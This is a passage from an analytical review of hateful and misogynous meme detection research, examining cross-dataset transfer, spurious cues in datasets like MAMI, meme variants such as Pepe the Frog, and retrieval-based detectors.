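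Kirk and colleagues found that a linear probe on CLIP's image encoder did as well on Pinterest memes as on Facebook's, though it received no text as a separate input. CLIP can still read some of the words in the image. Radford and colleagues found this ability strongest on datasets with digitally added text, including Facebook's memes. When they turned sentences from film reviews into images, a linear classifier on CLIP's output told positive sentences from negative ones with 80.5 percent accuracy.

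CLIP's image encoder captures both a meme's picture and the words on it. *Mapping Memes to Words for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (2023) gives this as the reason the image encoder does much better than the text encoder on Facebook's memes. Kirk and colleagues' result is therefore not evidence that pictures transfer better than words.

The third study is *Understanding the Generalizability of Hateful Memes Detection Models Against COVID-19-related Hateful Memes*, by Guo, Vishwamitra and colleagues. They labelled 5,000 memes from Twitter, 1,340 of them hateful, and tested three models that Facebook had trained on its own benchmark. The F1 scores for hateful memes were 0.33, 0.21 and 0.05, while flagging every meme would have given 0.42. Their definition of hate includes attacks on individuals and organisations that Facebook's rule allows, so the difference in labelling probably explains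 part of this failure too.

To see which input the models relied on, Guo and colleagues calculated gradients, which measure how much the score changes when the input changes slightly. The total for the image was 1.7 to 9 times the total for the text. Aggarwal and colleagues cite this as evidence that images are important, but such totals also depend on how many numbers represent each input and on the scale of those numbers.

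Guo and colleagues then removed one input at a time and got the opposite result. With the image blacked out, the three models' F1 scores were 0.21, 0.09 and 0.03. With the text removed, two models scored 0 and the third 0.02. Guo and colleagues concluded that the models attend more to images but get more useful information from text, which largely agrees with Aggarwal and colleagues. This test also has weaknesses, because the models were never trained on memes without text and a lower threshold might have given different scores.

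### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Gradients and Shapley values show what a particular model responds to, while removing an input shows how well that model performs without it. Neither approach shows directly whether a pattern learned from pictures on one platform still works on another.

The image information also differs between models. ResNet and the object detectors behind VisualBERT and UNITER capture what the picture shows, whereas CLIP also captures some of the text written in it.

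The datasets also differ in what they label, which partly determines whether text or images are more useful to a classifier. In *MemeLens*, Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues (2026) trained separate text-only and image-only classifiers for 38 labelling tasks drawn from public meme datasets. The average in-domain macro-F1 was 0.46 for text and 0.47 for images. On MAMI's main task, detecting misogyny, text scored 0.62 and images 0.61. On its narrower task of detecting memes that treat women as objects, text scored 0.50 and images 0.67.

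A fairer test of transfer would train text-only and image-only classifiers on the same memes from each of the three datasets, then test both on all three. Kirk and colleagues' Pinterest experiment comes closest, but its scores are too low to be conclusive. The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Aggarwal and colleagues make: the image encoders of 2019 and 2020 add little outside the dataset they were trained on, and text alone does not transfer well either.

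### Newer models and pooled datasets

Better encoders have not removed the loss of accuracy. In *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the CLIP-based Hate-CLIPper on HarMeme and tested it on Facebook's memes. Its AUROC was 0.52, compared with about 0.85 when they trained it on Facebook's memes. They then changed the training to place similar memes close together if they had the same label and far apart if they had opposite labels, which raised the AUROC to 0.59.

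On Facebook's benchmark, LLaVA, a VLM with 13 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.58 with only a prompt and 0.56 after fine-tuning on HarMeme. These results fill a gap in the matrix of Aggarwal and colleagues. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a meme, so flagging too few memes cannot alone explain the poor transfer from HarMeme.

Similar topics may make transfer easier, but the evidence is thin. *SyRHM* (2026) describes a system that looks up similar memes before judging a new one. It labelled 249 of the 354 test memes correctly when it drew on HarMeme's own Covid memes, 244 when it drew on memes from Facebook's benchmark, and 266 when it drew on MultiOFF, a set of offensive memes. The paper attributes MultiOFF's advantage to its political content. But HarMeme's companion set of political memes did no better than the Covid memes, and labelling every test meme harmless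 would get 230 right.

Shahroor and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM with eight billion parameters, on Facebook's memes alone and tested it on all 38 tasks. Its average macro-F1 was 0.495, barely above the 0.482 it scored without fine-tuning. Many of the tasks have little to do with hate, such as recognising metaphors or sarcasm, and some are in Arabic, Bengali or Chinese. The result is therefore stronger evidence of how narrow Facebook's training data are than of how well hate detection transfers.

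Fine-tuning a model on all the tasks together raised the average score to 0.62. This pooled model also did better on Facebook's benchmark, scoring 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a model fine-tuned on that benchmark alone. On MAMI's main task, the scores were 0.85 and 0.74, though the training set-ups differed in other ways too.

Datasets with incompatible labels can also be pooled if the model is told which rule to apply. Shahroor and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each dataset so that the model could learn a different rule for each. They warn that merging datasets without such care can make a classifier worse.

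The 0.62 is still an in-domain score, because the pooled model was trained on memes from every dataset in the test. Checking whether pooling helps on an unfamiliar platform would require training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. Shahroor and colleagues did not run that test, and they leave adapting to new datasets and labelling rules to future work.

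## Misogyny detectors and the cues they learn

In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, VisualBERT trained on MAMI scored 0.85 on MAMI itself but did no better than guessing on the other two datasets. The team that built MAMI has since studied which words and objects predict its labels. Many of these cues come from the way the team collected the memes.

### How MAMI's makers found and labelled their memes

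Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues built the MAMI dataset for a competition on detecting misogynous memes (*SemEval-2022 Task 5*, 2022). They took memes from Twitter, Reddit and meme sites such as 9GAG, Know Your Meme and Imgur. To find enough misogynous ones, they looked through threads of memes about women, discussions of famous women such as Michelle Obama, and anti-feminist forums. They also searched for hashtags such as #girl, #girlfriend and #feminist.

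Three crowdworkers labelled each meme, and the majority label was used. Of the 15,000 labelled memes, Fersini and colleagues released 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Half the memes in each set are misogynous, and each of these can belong to one or more of four subtypes.

| Subtype | What the meme does | Share of misogynous training memes | Share of misogynous test memes |
|---|---|---|---|
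| Shaming | Insults a woman's body or character | 25% | 29% |
| Stereotype | Reduces women to a fixed role, such as housework | 56% | 70% |
| Objectification | Treats a woman as a thing | 44% | 70% |
| Violence | Shows or calls for violence against women | 19% | 31% |

Fersini and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for whether a meme is misogynous and only 0.34 for the subtypes of misogyny. If annotators used the labels "misogynous" and "not misogynous" about equally often, a kappa of 0.58 means that any two of them agreed on roughly 79 percent of memes, and that about a third of the labels were decided by two votes to one. Fersini and colleagues call recognizing a misogynous meme "a quite simple task for humans", which seems to understate the difficulty.

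The winning team in 2022 combined several models and reached a macro-F1 of 0.834, while the median team scored 0.679. The highest score since then appears to be 0.88, which Rehman and colleagues reached in 2025, according to Britez's master's thesis, *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Misogynous and Sexist Meme Detection* (2025).

### A loss of accuracy inside one dataset

Classifiers do worse on MAMI's official test memes than on held-out training memes. In *Recognizing misogynous memes*, a study by several of MAMI's makers, Rizzi, Gasparini and colleagues (2023) found that VisualBERT's AUROC was 0.92 on the held-out memes and 0.77 on the official test. Recall for misogynous memes hardly changed, but the share of harmless memes wrongly flagged rose from 17 to 56 percent.

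The test set must therefore differ from the training set. The table above shows that the mix of subtypes differs, but this difference cannot explain false alarms on harmless memes. The harmless test memes may resemble misogynous ones more closely than the harmless training memes do.

VisualBERT's macro-F1 was 0.84 on memes held out from the training collection and 0.65 on the official test. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 0.85, close to the first figure, so their test memes may also have come from the training collection. If so, 0.85 is an inflated baseline for judging how much accuracy a classifier loses on other datasets.

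The competition entries had the same weakness. Of the 500 harmless memes, 109 were wrongly flagged by at least 49 of the 65 teams, whereas only 12 of the 500 misogynous memes were missed by that many. Of the 109 wrongly flagged memes, 38 percent contained words or phrases such as "woman", "kitchen", "dishwasher" or "make me a sandwich", and 31 percent showed close-ups of women.

### Words, objects and website names

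To find the cues behind such errors, Rizzi and colleagues gave every word in the training memes a bias score. They did the same for 14 kinds of object, such as "woman" and "broom", that an image-tagging service had detected in the pictures. For each meme containing a given word or object e, they estimated the probability that the meme is misogynous, first from all its words and objects and then with e left out. The bias score is the average difference:

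S(e) = average of [P(misogynous | all elements) − P(misogynous | all elements except e)]

The probabilities come from a naive Bayes model, which treats the words and objects in a meme as independent. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the element makes the misogynous label more likely. The table gives some of the strongest cues.

| | Towards misogynous | Towards not misogynous |
|---|---|---|
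| Words | dishwasher (0.34), chick (0.29), demotivational (0.29), imgur (0.27) | memeshappen (−0.30), mcdonald (−0.29), ambulance (−0.24) |
| Objects | dishwasher (0.36), broom (0.35), nudity (0.33), woman (0.17) | cat (−0.28), dog (−0.21), kitchen utensil (−0.16) |

"Imgur" is on the list because sites often print their name on a meme, and the OCR text includes it. Rizzi and colleagues explain that they took only misogynous memes from some of these sites. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a site's name as a sign of misogyny, which is useless for memes from elsewhere. In a follow-up study, *Misogynous Memes Recognition*, Balducci, Rizzi and Fersini also found some of the original search words among the strongest cues.

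"Dishwasher" is a different kind of cue. Sexist jokes do compare women to dishwashers, so the word is some evidence of misogyny, but how much depends on the number of harmless dishwasher memes in the collection. Some collections are much more skewed towards one subject. For *What is Beneath Misogyny*, Kanwar, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,130 memes as examples of misogyny, and 1,076 of them are about kitchens. If someone combined these with harmless memes on other subjects, a classifier could score well by recognising kitchens.

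A weak cue can do more damage than a strong one if it appears more often. The tag "woman" applies to 48 percent of the training memes, whereas only about 1 percent contain the word "dishwasher", so a slight tendency to flag pictures of women can cause more false alarms than a strong tendency to flag that word.

The scores describe the training data, so they show which shortcuts a classifier could learn. Rizzi and colleagues needed a separate test to find out whether a particular classifier uses them.

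### Three kitchen memes

An invented example shows what happens when a classifier relies on these cues. All three memes show a woman and mention a dishwasher:

- A sexist joke has a wedding photograph with the caption "My new dishwasher has arrived".
- A feminist parody has the same photograph with the caption "He ordered a dishwasher. He got a divorce lawyer."
- A harmless meme has a woman staring at a badly stacked machine, with the caption "How my flatmate loads the dishwasher".

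Only the first meme is misogynous under MAMI's rules. Suppose a classifier starts from even odds and uses only two cues. It has learned that the word "dishwasher" is five times as common in misogynous memes as in harmless ones, and that a picture of a woman is twice as common. These ratios roughly correspond to the bias scores of 0.34 and 0.17 when everything else in the meme is neutral. The classifier therefore gives all three memes odds of 5 × 2 = 10 to 1, or a probability of 0.91, of being misogynous.

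If the classifier ignores "dishwasher", the odds are 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67, again for all three. It may then raise fewer false alarms, depending on the threshold, but it still cannot distinguish the joke from the parody, because that requires identifying whom the caption mocks.

The competition entries had trouble with similar memes. Of the 109 harmless memes that most teams flagged, seven reversed the message of a misogynous cliché such as "back to the kitchen", and others expressed feminist ideas. Many systems also applied the "stereotype" label to memes of men in kitchens, although the annotators had not. Fersini and colleagues suggest that the systems may have detected subtle sexism that the annotators overlooked, but concede that the kitchen alone may have triggered the label.

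### How far correction helps

Rizzi and colleagues built a test set of 140 memes, half of them misogynous, around the cues they had found. It includes harmless memes with cues for misogyny, such as a joke about misusing a dishwasher, and misogynous memes with cues for harmlessness. A classifier that relies on the cues should do badly on it.

They then searched for the training settings, such as learning rate and network size, that gave two small models of their own the best average AUROC on MAMI memes and cue memes. Both models take the meme's text as input. One also takes the object tags, and the other takes an automatic description of the picture. They left VisualBERT at its standard settings.

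| Model | MAMI test, before | MAMI test, after | Cue test, before | Cue test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and object tags | 0.786 | 0.808 | 0.657 | 0.719 |
| Text and description | 0.757 | 0.780 | 0.762 | 0.793 |
| VisualBERT | 0.773 | – | 0.617 | – |

VisualBERT and the model with object tags did much worse on the cue test than on MAMI's own test, which suggests that they rely on the cues. The model with descriptions did not do much worse, perhaps because a description such as "a woman in a tank top" gives more detail than a bare tag.

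The correction had a modest effect, and only the improvement in the description model was statistically significant. Rizzi and colleagues report that this model's scores moved in the right direction for 86 of the 140 cue memes (61 percent), compared with about 70 expected from random changes. The settings were chosen using other memes with the same cues, so the gain may not extend to cues that nobody has listed. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for one insult does not correct for its synonyms.

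Balducci and colleagues tried more direct corrections on a combination of simpler classifiers. Replacing cue words in the training memes with a placeholder raised the AUROC on cue memes from 0.80 to 0.82 but lowered it on MAMI's test set from 0.78 to 0.76. They got similar results without changing the training, by reducing a meme's misogyny score whenever it contained a cue for misogyny. This second method would lower the scores of all three kitchen memes, including the sexist joke.

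None of these corrections helps much with misogynous memes that contain no obvious cue. Rizzi and colleagues categorised the misogynous memes that at least one of their final models had missed. The largest category, at 44 percent, was implied sexual references, such as a picture of an everyday object that resembles part of a woman's body, with a neutral caption. Another 20 percent mocked women's behaviour in relationships, and 18 percent called for violence, often by pairing a picture of a bruised woman with harmless words. Many of the missed memes, like the skunk meme in Facebook's benchmark, are offensive only when the picture and words are combined.

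### EXIST and datasets in other languages

EXIST, a dataset of sexist memes in English and Spanish, is the closest counterpart to MAMI. EXIST's makers collected memes through 250 Google Images queries related to sexism, according to *MEMEWEAVER* (Italiani, Gimeno-Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The labelled part has 4,044 memes, about 66 percent of them sexist.

Both datasets have labels for stereotypes, objectification and violence, but they may treat parodies differently. For one experiment, Italiani and colleagues prompted a VLM to look for memes that are sexist, describe a sexist situation or criticise sexist behaviour. If EXIST's annotators followed a similar definition, the feminist dishwasher meme would be positive in EXIST and negative in MAMI, which would be a concept shift.

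The different shares of positive memes matter too. Italiani and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1 on each dataset, which was 0.66 for MAMI and 0.43 for EXIST. These thresholds come from different models, so prevalence may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, a platform that kept MAMI's threshold when moving to memes like EXIST's would probably miss many sexist ones.

Datasets also exist for Tamil, Malayalam and mixed Hindi and English. The Hindi-English one, MIMIC, has 5,054 memes, about half as many as MAMI.

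### Why several good scores do not show transfer

Researchers often test a method on several datasets and present the results as evidence that it generalises. *M3Hop-CoT* (Kumari, Jain and Ekbal, 2024) does this with a system that asks a language model about a meme's emotions, target and context before classifying it. The paper uses MAMI, MIMIC and three other meme datasets, each with its own training and test memes.

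A training method can work on different datasets when labelled examples from each are available. But it produces a new classifier each time, and each classifier can learn its own shortcuts, such as the word "dishwasher" in MAMI or Donald Trump's face in HarMeme. A transfer test instead takes a classifier trained on one dataset and runs it unchanged on another, as a platform with no labelled memes of its own would have to do.

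The same problem affects comparisons of how hard different kinds of harmful memes are to detect. Thakur, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification*, trained one method separately on MAMI and on Facebook's memes, and it scored 0.70 on MAMI and 0.58 on Facebook's. They suggest that misogyny is easier to detect because it is directly tied to mentions of women. But a classifier that relies on such mentions will also flag harmless memes about women.

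Italiani and colleagues' evaluation of MemeWeaver comes closer to a transfer test. During training, the system compares the memes in each batch with one another, so that its representation of one meme draws on the others. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 on MAMI and 0.72 on EXIST. The 2022 winner scored higher on MAMI, although Italiani and colleagues, who compare MemeWeaver with only a few earlier systems, call its result a new state of the art. For EXIST, they took the model trained on MAMI and trained it further on about 3,200 labelled EXIST memes. The 0.72 therefore measures how well the model adapts with new labelled examples and doesn't show how well it would have done without them.

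Britez tested transfer between MAMI and EXIST in both directions. The system took a majority vote of three classifiers. Two used the meme's text and a description of the image, and the third used the text and the image itself. The vote detected sexism better than any of the three alone, even when all three had been trained on MAMI.

In the thesis's error analysis, the most common reason for a false alarm was the presence of women in the meme's picture or text, both within each dataset and across datasets. This fits the bias scores, where "woman" is a weak cue that applies to nearly half of MAMI's training memes. Testing on EXIST does little to expose this shortcut, because its memes also came from searches for memes about sexism. A harder test would use ordinary memes about women from a general feed.

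No study appears to have directly tested transfer between MAMI and the Hindi-English, Tamil or Malayalam datasets. Such a test would be hard to interpret, since a classifier trained on English memes could fail simply because it had not learned the language of the captions. Translating the captions first, as Italiani and colleagues did with EXIST's Spanish memes, would reduce that problem but could lose wordplay and cultural references.

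## How memes change as they move between communities and over time

MAMI, HarMeme and Facebook's benchmark are fixed collections, while the memes on a platform keep changing. Many memes share a template, which is a picture or layout that people reuse with new words or details. Each altered version is a variant. Some changes affect only how a meme looks, while others change its meaning without changing the picture.

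| Change | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Somebody crops an image, compresses it and reposts it. | A small covariate shift |
| Altering | A familiar caricature appears in a new costume or drawing style. | Covariate |
| Joining | A cartoon frog wears a Ku Klux Klan hood. | Mostly covariate, because the existing rule already covers the new picture |
| New meaning | Extremists adopt a picture of an everyday object as a code. | Concept |

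### The Happy Merchant

The Happy Merchant is a drawing of a Jewish man with exaggerated features, greedily rubbing his hands. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that monitors antisemitism, traces it to a cartoon by an artist who used the name A. Wyatt Mann, in the entry *The Happy Merchant* in its hate-symbol database. The cartoon also contained a racist drawing of a Black man, a rat and a cockroach. Somebody cut out the Jewish figure, perhaps as early as 2001, and put it online, where 4chan users altered and spread it. The stereotype is far older, and Jensen (2025), in *The "Happy Merchant" as an antisemitic hate picture*, dates aggressive images of Jews to the thirteenth century.

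White supremacists have since made a huge number of variants, but the meaning has hardly changed. A rule against attacks on religious or ethnic groups covers all the variants, so they are a covariate shift. A classifier trained only on the original drawing may miss them, but adding labelled examples of them to the training data should help.

### Pepe the Frog

Pepe the Frog first appeared in 2005 in an online comic by the artist Matt Furie, and internet users turned him into a meme with no racist meaning. In 2016, Twitter users sent Jewish people versions of Pepe with a Hitler moustache or a Klan hood (Fortune, 2016), and the ADL added him to its database of hate symbols that September. An anonymous white nationalist quoted in Prospect described a deliberate campaign to mix the frog with Nazi propaganda, but such boasts are hard to check.

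The frog in a Klan hood is a new picture, but anyone applying the old rule to it would call it hateful. The plain frog is harder to classify because a picture that used to be harmless now sometimes signals hate. According to the ADL's *Pepe the Frog*, far-right activists also used Pepe images as in-jokes, but most uses are still not bigoted, so the concept shift is only partial.

No single label for the plain frog works everywhere. Suppose 5 in 100 plain frogs on a general platform are far-right signals, compared with 60 in 100 on an extremist forum. If the classifier receives only the image, its most accurate label is "harmless" on the platform, where it will be wrong about 5 percent of the frogs, and "hateful" on the forum, where it will be wrong about 40 percent.

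In 2019, pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong adopted Pepe the Frog as a symbol. According to the Taipei Times (2019), people there and in mainland China knew him as the "sad frog", without the far-right associations, and he was already popular as a WhatsApp sticker. When protesters learned of his reputation in the West, they debated whether using him would harm their cause. Most seemed to favour keeping him, Bourke (2019) writes, and his creator, Matt Furie, emailed one protester his approval. Victor (2019) quotes a protester who hoped to "redefine Pepe in this movement".

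Pepe's far-right and Hong Kong meanings existed at the same time in different places, and the harmless one never went away. A classifier that had learned to flag frogs from American memes of 2016 would have raised false alarms in Hong Kong, and retraining it on newer American memes would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

Other symbols have changed more abruptly. In late 2023 a far-right Polish lawmaker used a fire extinguisher to put out Hanukkah candles in parliament. Extremists almost immediately adopted the extinguisher as a symbol of "fighting back" against Jews, according to the ADL's *Coded Hate*. A model trained on data from before the incident could not have learned this new meaning of an extinguisher shown alone, though it might still recognise the hostility in a meme of someone attacking a menorah with one. Extremists also use such codes to evade moderation, so these shifts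 tend to occur where classifiers are weak.

### Tracing memes across four platforms

Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, measured how memes vary and spread. They collected 160 million images posted between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board (/pol/) and Gab, a lightly moderated social network popular with the far right. They treated The_Donald, a Reddit community of Donald Trump's supporters, as a separate source. Their method had four main steps:

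1. They gave each image a perceptual hash, a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little when the image changes little.
2. They clustered the images from /pol/, The_Donald and Gab. Two images counted as close if their hashes differed in at most 8 bits, and an image with fewer than five close neighbours could be left out as noise.
3. They compared the most central image of each cluster with pictures from Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes, to find the meme's name.
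4. They matched images from all the platforms to the central images of the named clusters.

Between 63 and 69 percent of the images from the three fringe communities did not fit any cluster. The rest formed about 64,000 clusters, of which 12,600 matched a Know Your Meme entry. Three of the researchers checked 200 of these matches and judged 89 percent of them correct.

The clusters suggest how many forms one meme can take. The Happy Merchant accounted for 124 clusters on /pol/ alone, and frog memes for 525 across the three communities. The mix of memes also differed greatly between platforms. The Happy Merchant appeared in 3.8 percent of /pol/'s posts with identified memes and 1.1 percent of Gab's, but it was not among the 20 most common memes on Reddit or Twitter. A classifier trained on memes from Reddit or Twitter would have had few examples of the Happy Merchant in its training data.

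Jennifer and colleagues took their 4chan memes from this research group's collection. Such large families of variants make it more likely that the researchers' classifier achieved its near-perfect score within 4chan partly by recognising variants of images in its training data.

Zannettou and colleagues labelled a meme racist if its Know Your Meme entry had a tag such as "racism" or "antisemitism". The Happy Merchant's entry has such a tag but Pepe's does not, so an image of Pepe in a Nazi uniform counts as non-racist. The figures for racist memes therefore leave out much of the hateful material that people made from harmless templates.

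### Which communities spread memes

To estimate where memes spread from, Zannettou and colleagues fitted a Hawkes process to each cluster. This is a model in which every post temporarily raises the rate of further posts, in its own community and in others. The rate in community k at time t is

λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σ w(j→k) × g(t − tᵢ)

The background rate μₖ covers new memes and those arriving from outside the five communities. The sum runs over all earlier posts i, each in some community j at time tᵢ. The weight w is the number of posts in k that one post in j is expected to cause, and g describes how those posts are spread over time.

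The model then divides credit for each new post between the background and earlier posts. If the background contributes 1 unit to Reddit's rate at that moment and an earlier /pol/ post contributes 3, the /pol/ post gets 75 percent of the credit. That credit passes back through the chain of posts to the community where it started.

The table gives the results. The last column, calculated here, multiplies the two before it.

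| Source | Posts with identified memes | Posts caused elsewhere, per 100 | Total caused elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | 1,574,045 | 4.4 | 69,000 |
| Reddit without The_Donald | 581,803 | 12.3 | 72,000 |
| Twitter | 865,885 | 5.0 | 43,000 |
| The_Donald | 81,924 | 46.1 | 38,000 |
| Gab | 44,918 | 9.1 | 4,000 |

The_Donald was by far the most effective community at spreading memes relative to the number it posted, while most memes on /pol/ stayed there. Zannettou and colleagues call /pol/ the most influential community overall. It was the largest outside source of memes for Reddit, The_Donald and Gab, but Reddit excluding The_Donald caused slightly more meme posts in other communities in total.

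Racist memes spread from /pol/ to other communities less often than other memes did. On /pol/, 100 posts with racist memes led to about 1 post elsewhere, compared with 4.5 for other memes. A mainstream platform therefore receives only a small and unusual selection of the memes that fringe communities produce, and a random sample of /pol/ would not represent that selection well.

These estimates depend on which posts the researchers could see. The Twitter data are a 1 percent sample of tweets, so the true number of posts is much larger. Every cluster also started from images on /pol/, The_Donald or Gab, which leaves out memes that never reached those communities. *A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes* (2022) uses reverse image search to find communities instead of choosing them in advance. It looks for public English-language communities that mostly post memes, repeats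 the search until no new ones turn up, and then tracks new memes for a month.

Perceptual hashes also miss many variants. Zannettou and colleagues print the hashes of three pictures of Pepe in a Nazi officer's cap. The first two hashes differ by 6 bits, but the third differs from each of them by 12. Clustering can still join all three through other images between them. Step 4, though, compares a new image only with the cluster's central one, so it would miss a variant 12 bits from that centre.

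### Finding variants with CLIP

A hash depends on the arrangement of light and dark in a picture, so a familiar face on a different body can get a completely different hash. *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Qu et al., 2022) instead used CLIP's image encoder to search /pol/ images from 2016 and 2017 for variants of the Happy Merchant. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends more on what the picture shows than a hash does.

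The method relies on adding the embeddings of two images, which can give a rough description of an image that combines them. Qu and colleagues selected images whose embeddings were similar to the Happy Merchant's, but not so similar that the images were copies. For each variant, they searched for a second image, the "influencer", whose embedding came closest to the variant's when added to the Happy Merchant's. If the variant shows the Merchant's face on a cartoon character, for example, the influencer should be a picture of that character.

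CLIP also encodes text, so text can replace the second image. One can add the embedding of a country's name to that of the Happy Merchant and look near the sum for variants about that country. Qu and colleagues used this method to link variants to countries, people and organisations.

They found 3,321 pairs of variants and influencers. When they checked a sample by hand, 78 percent of the variants and 53 percent of the influencers were correct. If the sample is representative, about 2,600 of the variants are correct. That is accurate enough to give moderators a list to review, but removing everything on the list would also remove hundreds of unrelated images. The check doesn't measure how many variants the method missed.

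Qu and colleagues set the similarity thresholds by hand for this meme and board, and other memes would probably need different ones. The method also needs a known hateful meme as a starting point, so it is suited to covariate shift, where an old meme takes a new form. It would not have caught the change in the fire extinguisher's meaning, because the incident did not change the picture's embedding.

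*Evolver* (2024) applies the same idea to classification. For each new meme, the system retrieves several older memes that it may derive from, asks a VLM to summarise what is hateful in them, and adds the summary to the prompt. Finding out whether this retrieval keeps a detector accurate over time requires a separate test on dated posts.

### Hate speech benchmarks and changing language

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models keep up with changes in hate speech, using only English text and no images. One of its examples is "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. Like the plain frog, the word looks the same with either meaning.

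Two experiments tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, the Perspective API and several sizes of the open model FLAN-T5. The general-purpose models received a prompt, with no examples, to label each text "respectful" or "toxic".

In their first experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested models on 3,000 Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, dated 2017 to 2022, and calculated F1 separately for each year. Over time, most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at detecting harmless ones. GPT-4o had the highest average F1, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations between words and miss newer ones.

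Much of this pattern probably has a simpler cause, a smaller share of hateful posts in the later years. FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of 0 for hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled every post harmless. A model that does this has an F1 for harmless posts of 2q / (1 + q), where q is the share of harmless posts. FLAN-T5-small's F1 for harmless posts was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50 to 29 percent.

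A smaller share of hateful posts lowers F1 for those posts even if a model's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. Di Bonaventura and colleagues use mT0-large, another open model, as their main example of the decline. Its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. If its hit and false-alarm rates had stayed at their 2017 levels and only the share of hateful posts had changed, its F1 would also have been 0.38 in 2022, so the smaller share accounts for the whole decline. The same calculation gives 0.63 for GPT-4o, close to the measured 0.60. For FLAN-T5-xl, the smaller share explains only about half of the fall from 0.75 to 0.56, so some models may also have had more trouble with the later posts.

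In their second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested new vocabulary with 341 pairs of sentences, where the second sentence replaced one ordinary word in the first with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". The two sentences were meant to have the same meaning, so a model should give them the same label. Six of the 20 models gave different labels for more than 10 percent of the pairs. GPT-4o did so for 9.4 percent and the Perspective API for 2.9 percent.

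Prevalence cannot explain these changes, because each sentence is compared with another version of itself. But models may also change their labels when one familiar word replaces another. Testing a third version of each sentence, with an ordinary synonym, would help separate the effect of new words from the effect of rewording in general.

In both experiments, extra training on deliberately difficult examples did not help. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared four versions of a RoBERTa classifier, trained on successive rounds of sentences that people had written to make it misclassify them. The first version did better than the later three. Benign confounders serve a similar purpose in Facebook's meme benchmark, so adding more of them may not improve a classifier's accuracy on new memes.

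Di Bonaventura and colleagues then ranked the models on four fixed hate speech benchmarks and compared these rankings with the ones from their own experiments. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Fixed benchmark | Correlation with yearly Reddit scores | Correlation with new-word test |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.07 |
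| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.19 |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks are unreliable guides to performance as language changes. With only 20 models, however, all eight of the 90 percent confidence intervals include zero. Close agreement with the Reddit ranking is still unlikely, because the upper limits of those intervals are between 0.11 and 0.24. For the new-word test, the upper limits reach 0.53, so moderate agreement is possible.

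Time may not explain the mismatch with the Reddit ranking either. That ranking uses each model's average score over six years, so a model can come first while getting steadily worse, as GPT-4o did. The posts also come from a Singapore dataset, and local language and topics may be why different models do best on them than on the benchmarks. A cleaner test would compare rankings on older and newer posts from the same source, with the same share of hateful posts in each.

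The new-word results are the most relevant to memes, because meme captions pick up new slang. A classifier that misreads a new word in a sentence will probably misread it in a caption too. The experiments provide no evidence about new templates or pictures whose meaning has changed. A comparable test for images could give models both a meme and a version redrawn in a new template with the same message, and count how often the label changes.

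## Detectors that look up earlier memes, tested on posts from 2025

An ordinary classifier holds what it has learned in its weights, so it needs further training to handle a new kind of meme. A retrieval-based detector also has a store of labelled memes. It finds the stored memes most similar to a new one and uses their labels to classify it. When extremists adopt a new symbol, moderators can add labelled examples to the store, and later memes with that symbol should match them. The store can also help with concept shift, because people can change or delete labels that no longer apply.

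### Pulling memes together and pushing them apart

Looking up similar memes works only if similar memes tend to deserve the same label. The skunk and rose memes have the same words, so an encoder may give them similar embeddings. The closest match for a hateful meme could then be its harmless counterpart. Mei and colleagues found this problem in Hate-CLIPper and designed their 2023 method, retrieval-guided contrastive learning (RGCL), to correct it.

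RGCL leaves CLIP's encoders fixed and trains a small network on their output. For each training meme, the system finds the most similar meme with the same label and the most similar one with the opposite label, which is often a confounder. Training pulls the meme towards its same-label match. It pushes the meme away from the opposite-label match and from any other opposite-label memes in the same training batch. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

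loss = −ln [e^s⁺ / (e^s⁺ + Σ e^s⁻)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity to the same-label match, each s⁻ is the similarity to an opposite-label meme, and the maximum similarity is 1. If a hateful meme has a similarity of 0.5 to another hateful meme and 0.9 to its harmless copy, the loss is 0.91. If training changes these similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. The total loss also includes an ordinary classification loss.

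To judge a new meme, the system retrieves its K nearest neighbours from the store and lets them vote:

score = σ(Σ yₖ × sₖ)

A hateful neighbour has y = 1 and a harmless one has y = −1. Each neighbour's vote is weighted by its similarity s, and the function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If a meme has one hateful neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 and two harmless ones with similarities of 0.4 each, the total is 0.1 and the score is 0.52. The meme therefore counts as hateful even though most of its neighbours are harmless.

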